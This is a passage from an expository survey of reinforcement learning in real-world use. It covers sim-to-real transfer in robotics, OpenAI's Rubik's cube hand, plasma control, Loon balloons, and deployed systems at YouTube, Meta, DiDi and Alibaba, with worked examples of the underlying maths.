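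The usual remedy is to bring human behaviour back into training. *SPACeR* adds a reward for behaving as a large model of human driving would. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine self-play with a small amount of human driving data. Both are sensible ways to supply what the hand-written reward left out. Human drivers know what counts as normal behaviour at a junction, but they could not list it in advance, just as the facility managers could not list their constraints.

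Other researchers give the weights to the policy as an input and vary them during training, instead of looking for a single right set, so that one network learns to drive in many styles, from cautious to aggressive. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, part of a project to put such a policy on the streets of Tartu in Estonia, found that this produces the intended variety, but its policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance. Somebody will also still have to choose the weights for driving in Tartu.

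At least one commercial developer, the self-driving truck software company Plus, uses self-play to have its system practice difficult encounters millions of times (Plus, 2026). The planner generates several possible paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and other basic violations before the truck follows one. As in the cooling plants, the hard limits are outside the reward. The safety layer can reject a path that would cause a collision, but it doesn't determine how much delay to accept for a smoother ride.

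## Practising in a simulator: robots, fusion plasma and balloons

MuZero practised on the same codec it would later control, and Gigaflow's self-taught drivers stayed in their simulator. A robot trained in a simulator, by contrast, has to work in the real world, which behaves a little differently. Friction may be higher, a motor may respond a few milliseconds late, or there may be shadows that the simulator left out. Developers still use simulators because practising on the real machine is slow, wears out parts and can be dangerous.

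Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π),

where ψ is any measure of performance, such as the share of objects a robot picks up, taken once in the simulator and once in reality. The loss can come from what the policy observes, from what its actions do, from how the world responds or from the reward. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate this loss from the underlying difference between the two environments. That difference never disappears, because no simulator reproduces every effect of friction, noise and delay. But a policy can still perform well if it tolerates the differences, so much of the work in this field aims at tolerance as well as accuracy.

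### How far a small error can reach

Let ε be the largest share of probability that a simulator assigns to the wrong next states, whatever the current state and action. If ε is 0.01, for example, the simulator may leave out an event that really happens one time in a hundred. Suppose also that the simulator gets the rewards right, and that they lie between 0 and R_max. Then the simulated value of any fixed policy differs from its true value by at most

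γ × R_max × ε / (1 − γ)².

This result is called the simulation lemma. The square comes from two effects. At a single step, the worst mistake swaps a future that earns the maximum reward for one that earns nothing, which reduces the total discounted reward by up to R_max / (1 − γ). Such a mistake can happen at every step, and adding up the discounted steps gives another factor of 1 / (1 − γ). Some versions, such as the one in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), have an extra 2 in the denominator because their ε includes both the probability missing from the right states and the surplus probability in the wrong ones.

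With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, a policy that earns the full reward at every step has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, so it allows a simulator that is 99% right at every step to produce an error of up to 99 in a policy's value.

This is a worst case, and the bound overstates even that. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it counts some of the same probability repeatedly, although a future that has gone wrong cannot go wrong again. Their exact bound for these numbers is about 50, and a simple example reaches it. A simulated robot hand holds a ball and earns 1 at every step for ever, which is worth 100. The real hand is identical except that it has a 1% chance of dropping the ball at each step, after which it earns nothing. Its true value is 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, so the simulator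 overstates the value by about 50.

Most errors do much less damage than the lemma allows. Rawat tested it on a small problem about when to replace an engine, using models estimated from samples. With 25 samples for each combination of state and action, the average error in value was 0.50. The lemma's bound averaged 14, more than any policy in that problem could be worth. In every run, the best policy in the estimated model was also the best in reality, since a simulator can give the wrong values for actions and still rank them correctly.

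A learning program searches for policies that score well in the simulator, so it tends to find ones that score well only because the simulator is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation, and notes that it can get worse the more a program plans inside a flawed model. It resembles reward hacking, except that the error is in the simulated physics instead of the reward. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from using the policy that scores best in the simulator can be up to twice the error in valuing a single policy, since the simulator may overestimate that policy and also underestimate the one that is really best.

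How quickly errors grow depends on the system as well as the simulator. Let L be the factor by which one step can stretch a small difference between two states. If each prediction is off by up to ε, the error after H steps can reach

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

With an error of one millimetre per step and L = 1.1, the prediction could be off by more than a metre after 50 steps. With L = 0.9, it can never be off by more than a centimetre, however many steps are simulated. Small simulator errors therefore matter much less in systems where disturbances shrink than in systems where they grow.

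### Fitting, varying and correcting the simulator

The obvious remedy is to make the simulator match the machine. In system identification, engineers send the same commands to the real system and the simulated one, compare the movements, and adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays until the movements match. This works for properties that someone has thought to include and that stay constant. Battery voltage, an example from Aljalbout and colleagues, drops under load and changes with temperature and age, so a worn battery gives a robot less force than the simulator predicts.

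Domain randomisation takes nearly the opposite approach. Developers train the policy across many different simulators in the hope that reality will look like one more of them. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, write the objective as

maximise over π: E_{μ∼ρ} [ E_{τ∼p(τ|π,μ)} [ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] ].

Here μ is a list of physical settings, ρ is the range of settings the developers draw from, and τ is one run of policy π in a simulator with those settings. The inner average is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective for a single simulator. The outer average covers all the simulators, so a trick that depends on one exact value of friction adds little to it. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) uses a discounted version of the same objective for soft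 robots, where the settings can include how far a material bulges sideways when squeezed.

Peng and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table with a robot arm. They varied 95 simulator settings, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck, the height of the table and the delay between actions. The policy performed about as well on the real arm as it had in simulation.

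A policy that must work under every setting risks becoming too cautious, because the best push for a slippery puck is wrong for a sticky one. Peng and colleagues therefore gave the policy a memory, so that it could use the first few movements to identify the kind of puck and adjust. This amounts to system identification during the task, and nobody has to specify which properties to estimate.

Developers can also let the policy finish its training on real data. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2019 project in which a robot arm, trained mostly in simulation, learned to grasp with 5,000 real attempts, compared with 580,000 for an earlier system. They argue that a problem remains because developers usually freeze the policy at deployment, while the robot continues to wear out. They think a system that still receives a reward after deployment should keep learning from it.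 That is a reasonable aim for software that suggests lines of code, but harder to accept for a machine that can hurt someone while it experiments.

### OpenAI's robot hand

In October 2019 OpenAI showed a human-like robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), an ordinary program worked out the solution, and the policy had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube. Each goal was either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that another face was on top. The policy received a reward for progress towards the current goal, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for dropping the cube.

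Akkaya and colleagues first calibrated the simulated hand against the real one. They added simulated tendons and pulleys because the real fingers, like human ones, bend at one joint before the next. The cube was harder to simulate because it has 26 small pieces that rub, jam and snap into place. When the team modelled the pieces as perfect cubes, the simulated puzzle locked far too easily, and bevelling the edges by 1.4 millimetres helped. They matched the simulated cube to a real one only roughly and relied on randomisation to cover the remaining differences.

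Earlier work at OpenAI had required people to choose the range of each setting by hand. The new method, automatic domain randomisation, chose the ranges during training:

1. Training begins in a single simulated environment that matches the calibrated hand.
2. Every so often, the system sets one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and measures how well the policy does.
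3. If the average result passes a threshold, that edge moves outwards. If the result falls below a lower threshold, the edge moves back in.
4. The policy continues training on the new ranges.

The simulated conditions therefore moved further from normal as the policy improved. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8), and the side of the cube between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres. The policy trained for about 13,000 simulated years over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

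The team measured the sim-to-real gap with a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a plain block to one orientation after another. A run ended after 50 successes in a row, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or took too long.

| How the simulators varied | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 39.8 |
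| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 14.7 |

The simulated scores are so similar that they would have been almost no help in choosing between the policies. The difference appeared only on the real hand, and each of those figures comes from just ten trials. The team also retested an older policy of its own, which had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. This time it averaged 4.0, presumably because the hand and the rest of the set-up had changed.

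The gap between simulation and reality was even larger for the cameras. A network trained without any randomisation to estimate the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality, which is close to useless. With randomisation, the errors were about 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees in reality.

For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials of each policy, all with the same scramble. A full solve required 43 successful goals in a row, of which 26 were face turns and 17 were flips. The best policy got at least halfway in six trials and finished in two. Getting halfway is equivalent to solving a cube that needs about 15 face turns. No cube needs more than 26, and almost all need fewer, so this scramble was a very hard case. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges never got halfway.

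These results also depended on a cube with internal sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the system had to read these angles through its cameras, it got halfway in 20% of trials and never finished.

A success rate of 20% over 43 goals works out at about 96% for each goal, assuming the goals are equally hard and independent. The hand was therefore good at each individual move, but dropping the cube ended the trial, much like the ball in the example above. Factories need robots that can complete a long series of moves without failing, which is harder than usually getting a single move right.

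Tests gave good evidence that the policy adapted as it went along. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at roughly four seconds. It slowed down again when the team wiped its memory. The team had not trained the real hand to cope with a rubber glove, tied fingers or someone poking the cube with a plush giraffe, but it could still perform several turns and flips under each of these conditions.

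### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI decided to end its robotics research in October 2020, a year after the demonstration. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, revealed this the following summer in a podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?* He said that a lack of data had held robotics back compared with other fields. The team had first believed that data generated by the robots themselves, plus reinforcement learning, would take them very far. By 2021 he thought that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge body of existing material such as text, gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", but no such body of material existed for robots.

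OpenAI gave a related reason in its statement in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*: other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, were leading to faster progress. VentureBeat also suspected commercial pressure, since robotics is expensive and OpenAI had recently taken a billion dollars from Microsoft.

Zaremba, who led the team, said he still believed strongly in its approach and would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. So the closure does not prove that the method had reached its limit. But the robot hand never got beyond a demonstration, and Zaremba thought something was missing that more simulated practice would not supply.

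### Walking and racing

In the same interview, Zaremba complained that people had been making simulated humanoids walk for years, "but none of it works in reality". Four-legged robots were already an exception. At ETH Zurich, researchers measured how the motors of a robot called ANYmal really behaved, trained a small network to imitate them, and put this network into the simulator. In 2020 they reported that a policy trained only on simulated hard ground could walk through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water, none of which the simulator contained. The policy had learned to react when a foot slipped or sank, whatever the cause.

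Faster simulators also helped. Aljalbout and colleagues credit much of the progress in walking to software that runs thousands of simulated robots at once on graphics processors, and report that the same approach has since worked for two-legged robots. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) ranks robot systems from level 0 (policies tested only in simulation) to level 5 (commercial products). OpenAI's hand would be at level 1 (limited laboratory tests). Walking has reached level 5. In 2024 Boston Dynamics announced that the standard software of Spot, the four-legged robot it sells for industrial inspection, included a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which works together with the company's older controller.

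Drone racing is an especially useful case because it is already a game. The objective is clear, since the fastest drone through the gates wins, and the main thing missing is an exact simulator. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time on the course. It flew using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer.

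Swift learned in a simulator, but its first flights on the real course showed where the simulator was wrong. The team recorded the errors in the drone's estimate of its position and in its predicted movement, fitted a statistical model to them, added the model to the simulator and trained Swift further. This method combined system identification with fine-tuning and needed only a small amount of real flying. The course was indoors and known in advance, and Swift could not recover from a crash as a human pilot sometimes can. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, a tougher test because the competitors did not control the venue.

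### Why touch is harder

A robot hand does its whole task through contact, while a flying drone touches only air. The drone's motion depends on a few forces that change smoothly, so a modest correction learned from real flights can fix most of the simulator's errors. Walking does involve contact, but each footfall is brief, the foot is simple, and the robot has another chance at the next step. Exactly where the foot lands also doesn't matter much, as long as the robot stays upright.

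Real contact is complicated at a very small scale. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how surfaces deform under pressure, how friction changes with speed, and how two objects can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. A tiny difference in force can determine whether a fingertip sticks or slips, and the object moves completely differently in each case. L is large in these situations, and small errors grow fastest. A walking robot spends much of its effort correcting disturbances, which keeps L down.

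To keep the computation fast, simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, reduce an area of contact to a few points, and approximate the laws of friction. These simplifications can produce forces that do not exist in reality, or grips that work in the simulator but fail on a real robot hand. Engineers know more accurate equations for some of these effects, but every extra detail slows the simulator down, and the method depends on gathering years of practice in days. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on training robot hands that control how hard they grip, identifies this trade-off between accuracy and computation as a reason why policies fail to make good use of touch.

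Simulating chess never required trading accuracy for speed, because a computer can apply the game's exact rules quickly. In robotics, accurate simulators tend to be slowest for the tasks that need them most.

### Robot hands after pretraining

Zaremba suggested in 2021 that robots might need very powerful models of video, just as language programs had benefited from powerful models of text. Much of the field has since moved in this direction. A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on images and text from the web. Developers then train it on recordings of robots, often made while a person steers the arms, so that it outputs movements as well as words.

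Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example of a robot model pretrained on web data. In situations that its robot data did not cover, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked that pretraining. RT-2 could apply what it had learned from web text and images, for instance by picking out an object that no robot had ever handled. Zaremba's guess that pretraining was what was missing looks right so far.

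Pretraining mostly teaches a model what to do. A video shows a hand opening a jar, but it does not record how hard the fingers press, so the model still has to learn touch from robots. Reinforcement learning is now being used again for this part of the training. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that one of its pretrained models had learned from its own attempts and from human corrections on real robots. On some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry, this more than doubled the amount of work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. Practising on real robots avoided simulator errors, but every attempt took real time and somebody had to judge the outcome.

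Robotics researchers still use simulation. The review by Aljalbout and colleagues, written for a 2026 volume, lists assembly, two-armed handling and training that mixes simulated and real data among simulation's successes. It also lists contact, deformation and variation between materials as open problems. Robots in 2026 thus attempt a much wider range of manipulation tasks than they did when one solved a Rubik's cube. It is harder to tell how much their reliability has improved, because much of the published evidence comes from developers testing their own robots on tasks they chose.

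### Shaping plasma with magnets

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse, away from the walls. The plasma is unstable, so a controller has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second to keep it in place. Engineers traditionally design a set of separate controllers and rework them when physicists want a differently shaped plasma.

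In February 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported in *Nature* that a single neural network had controlled the plasma in TCV, the centre's research tokamak. The network read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils ten thousand times a second. It had learned entirely in a simulator, where the reward measured how closely the plasma matched the position, current and shape the researchers specified. It produced several plasma shapes that interest fusion researchers, and briefly held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

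The simulator was good enough for two reasons. First, physicists have reliable equations for how a plasma's shape and position respond to magnets, though they cannot predict everything that happens inside it. Second, the team dealt with what the equations left out by varying the plasma's uncertain properties during training, as in domain randomisation, and by steering the policy away from conditions that the simulator was known to handle badly. DeepMind's cooling controllers similarly discarded actions whose effects they could not predict.

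Behdin and colleagues note that the policy stayed fixed after training. They say a fixed policy suited landmark projects of this kind because the setting was stable or easy to simulate, or because the policy was used only briefly or locally. An experiment on TCV lasts about two seconds. The policy makes some 20,000 decisions in that time, but parts don't wear and conditions don't drift as they would in a power station that runs for months.

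The first version also had weaknesses compared with conventional controllers. It settled slightly off target and needed a long training run for each new shape. In 2023 the team reported changes that improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and cut training time to a third or less. It also reported new experiments on TCV that supported the simulated results.

A separate group, led from Princeton, worked on a problem where the equations are less helpful. In some conditions the magnetic field lines in a plasma tear and reconnect, which can end the experiment abruptly. The group trained a network on records of past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict these tears, then used the network as the simulator for reinforcement learning. In 2024 the group reported that the resulting controller had kept the plasma stable by adjusting its heating and shape before a tear could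 form. A simulator learned from records covers only conditions close to those that operators have already tried, but this restriction was fairly natural here because nobody wanted the controller to explore far beyond them.

In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC that it hopes will produce more energy than the plasma takes in. The partners planned to use simulation and reinforcement learning to look for good ways to run the machine before it was finished. By the definitions used here, tokamak control is a repeated demonstration on real machines. It solves one of the many problems in building a working fusion power station, and it may well be used routinely in experiments long before anyone sells electricity from fusion.

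### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to bring internet access to places without phone masts. A Loon balloon had no engine to push it sideways, so it could steer only by rising or sinking to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. It had to stay within about 50 kilometres of its station to keep people connected. The controller had to plan hours ahead with poor forecasts and limited solar power.

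Loon and Google researchers trained a controller by reinforcement learning on historical wind records. No simulator can reproduce the exact winds a balloon will meet, because turbulence magnifies tiny differences, so the team added random variations to the records and trained the controller on many plausible wind patterns. Recorded winds are very useful for training because a balloon does not change the wind, so the same day's weather can be reused for any number of different flights. In a simulator built from business records, by contrast, the customers might have acted differently under a different policy.

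The team then compared the new controller with Loon's existing one, which engineers had refined over years of flights, in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific Ocean. The learned controller kept its balloons near their station more of the time. Loon also used it at other locations around the world. The results, published in *Nature* in December 2020, are some of the clearest evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can beat a good conventional system at a job a company needs done.

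In January 2021, less than two months later, Alphabet announced that it was closing Loon. The company had not found a way to cut its costs enough to sustain a lasting business. Better navigation would have helped a little, since a fleet that drifts less can cover an area with fewer balloons. But Loon still had to build, launch and replace those balloons, and sell the service to people who could not pay much.

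Loon's controller and OpenAI's robot hand both went out of use, but for different reasons. The hand had never been compared with another way of doing a useful job, and its developers moved to methods they expected to progress faster. Loon's controller had outperformed the method it was compared with, but its use ended when the company closed. Google researchers later published an open simulator of the balloon task, the Balloon Learning Environment, as a test problem for new learning algorithms.

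## Small decisions made millions of times: recommendations, bidding, dispatch and stock

Loon's controller worked, but the company could not make money. A learning program was more likely to stay in use at a large online platform, because these platforms were already profitable and made the same small decision millions of times a day. Even a tiny gain from each choice of video, bid or driver adds up to a great deal over a year.

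Rawat's survey has a chapter on reinforcement learning in the field, which is useful because he counts only cases with documents describing what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards it had and how somebody measured its effect. Many papers labelled "real-world" report only results from a simulator or from old records, and he treats these separately, which leaves few cases. Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, a set of realistic test problems, likewise write that adoption of reinforcement learning is still limited in many real applications.

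Four of the best-documented systems had these roles:

| System | What the learner set | What stayed in place | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | The nominations of one program among several | The other nominating programs and the model that ranks the videos | 0.85% more watch time |
| Meta advertising bids | A couple of dozen numbers in the bidding rule | The rule itself | 0.17% gain in the platform's performance metric |
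| DiDi ride-hailing | A value for each location in the city | The program that matches drivers to passengers | 1.3% more driver income |
| Alibaba stock | How much of each product to order | The general form of the ordering rule | One to two days less stock, with no more shortages |

### Learning from what YouTube had already shown

YouTube's learner, which Google researchers described in 2019, was one of several programs that each picked a short list from millions of videos. A separate model then ranked all the videos on those lists and built the page.

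A recommender can learn whether a video was a good choice only by showing it to someone, so the policy had to learn mostly from records of what other systems had chosen. Such records cover some items much more than others. Rawat recounts a simulation with ten items, where item i earns a reward of i, so item 10 is the best. The old policy chose item i with probability (11 − i)/55, so it showed worse items more often. A learner that reinforces whatever earned a reward in these records ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward times its past exposure, or i × (11 − i). It picks items 5 and 6 most often, about 14% of the time each, and item 10 less than 5% of the time.

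The remedy is to weight each recorded choice by

π(a|s) / β(a|s),

where π is the new policy's probability of choosing item a in state s and β is the old policy's. If the new policy would choose item 10 a fifth of the time and the old one chose it one time in 55, each record of item 10 counts eleven times. With these weights the learner found the best item.

Very large weights are dangerous because a few lucky records can dominate the training. YouTube capped the weights at about 20. When the team raised the cap to about 150, watch time fell by 0.52%, a large loss compared with the gains in this work.

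The team made a second correction because YouTube shows many videos at once. It multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the probability that the policy picks the video and K was 16. The multiplier is close to 16 for a video the policy rarely picks and nearly zero for one it picks half the time. Training therefore stops raising a video's probability once the video is almost sure to make the list, and shifts to other candidates. In a live comparison with the previous version, this change produced the 0.85% gain in watch time, though people viewed 0.16% fewer videos.

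The usual argument for reinforcement learning here is that today's recommendation changes what a person will want tomorrow. The experiments did not test this separately, and Rawat notes that the researchers never compared different discount factors. The gain is therefore good evidence that correcting lopsided records helps, but much weaker evidence that planning ahead does. Watch time is also only a proxy, which is easy to count but can include a lot of viewing that people later regret.

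The recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also trains without access to live users. It corrects for several successive choices by multiplying their weights together, so the combined weight can grow quickly. For example, ten choices with a weight of 2 each give a combined weight of 1,024.

### Adjusting the rule behind Meta's bids

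Advertisers on Meta's platforms cannot bid by hand in thousands of auctions a second, so a Meta program bids for them. The program spends advertisers' money, and both they and Meta want to be able to understand what it does. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) therefore kept the existing bidding rule, a fairly simple formula, and let the learning algorithm adjust only the formula's parameters. They used neural networks only during training.

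They also kept the learner off the live system until it had finished training, because at Meta's scale even a slightly bad policy can lose millions of dollars within hours. The data came from the old rule, with random variation of typically about 5% added to each bid because, as in the cooling plants, records of a fixed rule alone would have been little use for judging alternatives. Even this variation reduced performance by about half a per cent on a small share of the traffic for two weeks, which the team considered close to the most it could accept.

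That was probably worthwhile. If the share was 5%, for example, the experiment lost 0.05% of one week's total value, and a lasting gain of 0.17% on all traffic would recover that in about two days. Most companies have far less traffic over which to spread the loss from an experiment.

The records covered about 200,000 week-long campaigns and 1.2 billion decisions. A learner that trains only on records tends to overrate actions that seldom appear in them, because nothing corrects estimates that are too high. Korenkevych and colleagues added a penalty that lowered the estimated value of unfamiliar bids, and used a simulator to choose its strength. Performance swung wildly when the penalty was weak, and the policy hardly changed when it was very strong.

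In the simulator, the chosen setting improved on the old rule by more than 0.5%. In a live test of about 50 billion advertising impressions, the gain was 0.17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.30%. After the launch, the team ran the test in reverse, with the old rule as the challenger, and measured a 0.16% advantage for the new setting. Both live results were about a third of the simulated gain.

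### Where a driver will be after the next trip

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, has to plan slightly further ahead, because a trip may leave the driver around the corner from the next passenger or half an hour away. Every two seconds, DiDi's matching program collects waiting passengers and free drivers and finds the set of pairs with the highest total score. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022) kept this program and changed the scores.

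The learner keeps a table with a value V for every location, which estimates how much a driver there will go on to earn. In simplified form, the score of a match is

fare + V(destination) − V(current location).

Suppose a driver's current location is worth 22. One passenger would pay 10 for a ride to a quiet suburb worth 20, and another would pay 8 for a ride to a busy station worth 26. The first match scores 8 (10 + 20 − 22) and the second scores 12 (8 + 26 − 22), so the driver goes to the station despite the lower fare. The real formula also accounts for the chance of a cancellation and the distance to the passenger.

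The system updates the table every ten seconds from the matches it has just made. The table is unreliable early in the day, so simulator tuning gave the fare more weight in the morning and location more weight later. In one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end.

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tested the system in five cities for two weeks, switching between the old and new scoring every three hours. They could not easily have run both at once, because the two would have competed for the same drivers. Alternating is also imperfect, because the old system starts with drivers wherever the new one left them.

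Driver income rose by 1.98%, 1.26%, 0.28% and 0.15% in four of the cities and fell by 0.74% in the fifth. The average of 1.34% gives most weight to the two largest samples, which also had the largest gains. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that in small cities, with few drivers and few passengers, sending the nearest driver already works well. They report no margins of error for individual cities, so the fall in the fifth may be noise.

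In December 2021 DiDi made the system its main method of dispatch in one large city outside China. A comparison with other cities put the improvement there at 5.3%, but the 1.3% figure is safer to rely on because the company does not name the measure behind the 5.3%, and the comparison did not switch back and forth between the old and new systems.

### Replaying the demand for stock

Stock control is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. A shop's stock follows simple arithmetic:

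stock tomorrow = max(stock today − demand, 0) + deliveries.

Suppose a shop starts Monday with 60 units, and customers want 30 on Monday, 50 on Tuesday and 15 on Wednesday. Without a delivery, it runs out on Tuesday. With a delivery of 40 units on Tuesday morning, it serves everyone and finishes Wednesday with 5 left. The same calculation works for any ordering policy if there is a record of demand and the orders would not have changed what customers wanted. Loon's researchers could reuse old wind records for the same reason. A year of sales records therefore serves as a simulator nearly as good as the rules of a game.

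The weak point is that shops record sales rather than demand. When a product sells out at noon, nobody knows how many people would have bought it in the afternoon. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba estimates this unrecorded demand by extrapolating from the time the product ran out. The assumption that stock orders don't affect demand is also only roughly true, since a customer who finds one brand sold out may buy another.

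Alibaba sells more than 100,000 products of its own on its Tmall shopping site, from about 20 main warehouses. That makes over a million combinations of product and warehouse, and each needs regular decisions about how much to order. Since October 2025, one learned policy has made all of these decisions, which gives it much broader control than the learning systems at YouTube, Meta or DiDi had.

It works partly because the team built some old knowledge into it. In inventory theory, a standard rule is to choose a target level and order whatever is missing:

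order = max(target − stock on hand and on its way, 0).

The neural network sets the target using information such as forecasts, recent sales and planned promotions, and the formula turns that target into an order. A network that chose the order directly could in principle learn the same behaviour, but it would first have to learn that a full warehouse needs no more stock. In tests on later sales records, a version without this formula and a related one left products out of stock on 10 more days in every hundred and held each unit about six days longer. Both versions had the same limited tuning, which takes about a day per attempt at this scale.

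Setting the objective still required human judgement. Too little stock loses sales and too much ties up money, but Alibaba could not measure the cost of a sale that never happened. For these tests, it decided that cutting the share of days out of stock by one percentage point was worth about as much as cutting the average unit's time in the warehouse by two days.

In a pilot in July 2024, stock turned over 9.5 days faster and products were out of stock slightly less often. But Alibaba had picked the products because their stock was badly managed, and some would probably have improved anyway. The rollout in April 2025 gives a more believable figure. Stock turned over one day faster for imported products and two days faster for domestic ones than in a simulation of the old methods for that month, with no clear change in shortages. Alibaba estimates that this cut its stock by 350 million yuan,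 or 7%, and saves about 13 million yuan a year in financing costs. This is the company's own estimate and depends on the simulation, though a simulation is easier to trust here than in most businesses.

### When the other bidders are learning too

Advertising records can also serve as a simulator. Alibaba has complete logs of the auctions on its search pages, including the competing bids, so it can calculate which auctions a different bid would have won. But this works only while everyone else keeps bidding the same way.

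*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (2018) describes a system that Alibaba tested on this platform. Once an hour, the learner chose a setting for each advertiser's bidding formula, and the formula then set the bid in every auction that hour. The learner was a deep Q-network, which DeepMind had made famous by teaching it to play Atari games, so this is one of the more direct transfers from games to business.

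In the live tests Rawat reports, the learner increased the value of purchases per unit of advertising cost by 35% for ten advertisers who bid on different keywords. With a thousand advertisers competing against each other, the same method gained only 6%. One program can profit by bidding 10% more and winning more auctions, but if every program does this, they all win about as many auctions as before and pay more for them. Competition is the obvious cause of the smaller gain, though it may not explain the whole drop because the two tests involved different advertisers.

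Alibaba recovered part of the loss by rewarding each program for the total sales of all the advertisers as well as its own advertiser's sales. This discouraged programs from winning business at other advertisers' expense, and the gain rose to 13%. The change made sense for the platform, but it meant that each program no longer served only its own advertiser. A shoe company presumably wants its bidding program to sell its own shoes, even if a rival sells fewer.

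Stronger opponents make self-play in chess more useful, but in a market they can use up the gain itself.

### The companies founded on poker programs

Poker programs search for strategies that hold up when opponents adapt, so they were expected to be good at this kind of problem. In two-player poker, where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Libratus computed an approximation to such a strategy. The guarantee does not carry over to a market with a thousand bidders, or to a negotiation in which both sides can gain.

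Sandholm's company Strategic Machine was meant for commercial uses, including pricing and finance. He founded a second company, Strategy Robot, for defence, intelligence and other government work. In 2019, Sandholm and Brown published a paper in *Science* on Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. They disclosed that most of its code was earlier work from Sandholm's laboratory, and that both companies held exclusive licences to that work.

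The best-documented customer is the American military. *Wired* reported in January 2019 that Strategy Robot had a two-year contract with the US Army, worth up to 10 million dollars, to support a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Sandholm would not discuss the projects in detail, but said the technology could handle simulations involving decisions such as where to place military units. The contract is evidence that the Army was interested enough to pay for development, but not that officers used the result or that it gave better advice than their existing war games.

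Several of the researchers who built DeepStack, another poker program that beat professional players, founded EquiLibre Technologies in Prague to apply similar methods to trading.

None of these companies seems to have published a comparison with an incumbent, and Rawat's table of confirmed deployments includes no system based on a poker program. By the definitions used here, the announced uses have stalled, but that label means very little because the companies would have good reasons to stay silent whether or not their products worked. A trading firm would be foolish to publish a strategy that makes money. A customer's model of a negotiation or a battle would reveal what the customer wants and what it would give up to get it.

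### The conditions these systems shared

Rawat uses the cases he could confirm to describe where reinforcement learning has worked. The decision recurs very often and its results arrive quickly. The learner controls one narrow part of a system that already works well. The company can measure the effect with some kind of live comparison, mistakes are small and reversible, and the old method remains available as a fallback. The cooling controllers and the video codec largely fit this description too.

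Rawat also lists as a condition records of how likely the old system was to take each action, since these are needed to calculate the YouTube weights. This condition has more exceptions than the others. YouTube had to estimate many of these probabilities because some of its older systems did not record them. Alibaba does not need them for its stock policy, since it can replay the demand. They matter most where a company cannot calculate what a different action would have led to.

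A company should also check that it needs reinforcement learning. Facebook's Horizon, a platform for training reinforcement learning policies, does this by fitting a model to past records before training begins. If nothing in the current state helps predict the next one, planning ahead has no benefit, and predicting the immediate result is enough. Facebook's notifications passed this check because sending one now can affect whether people come back later. A learned policy replaced the previous system for some notifications.

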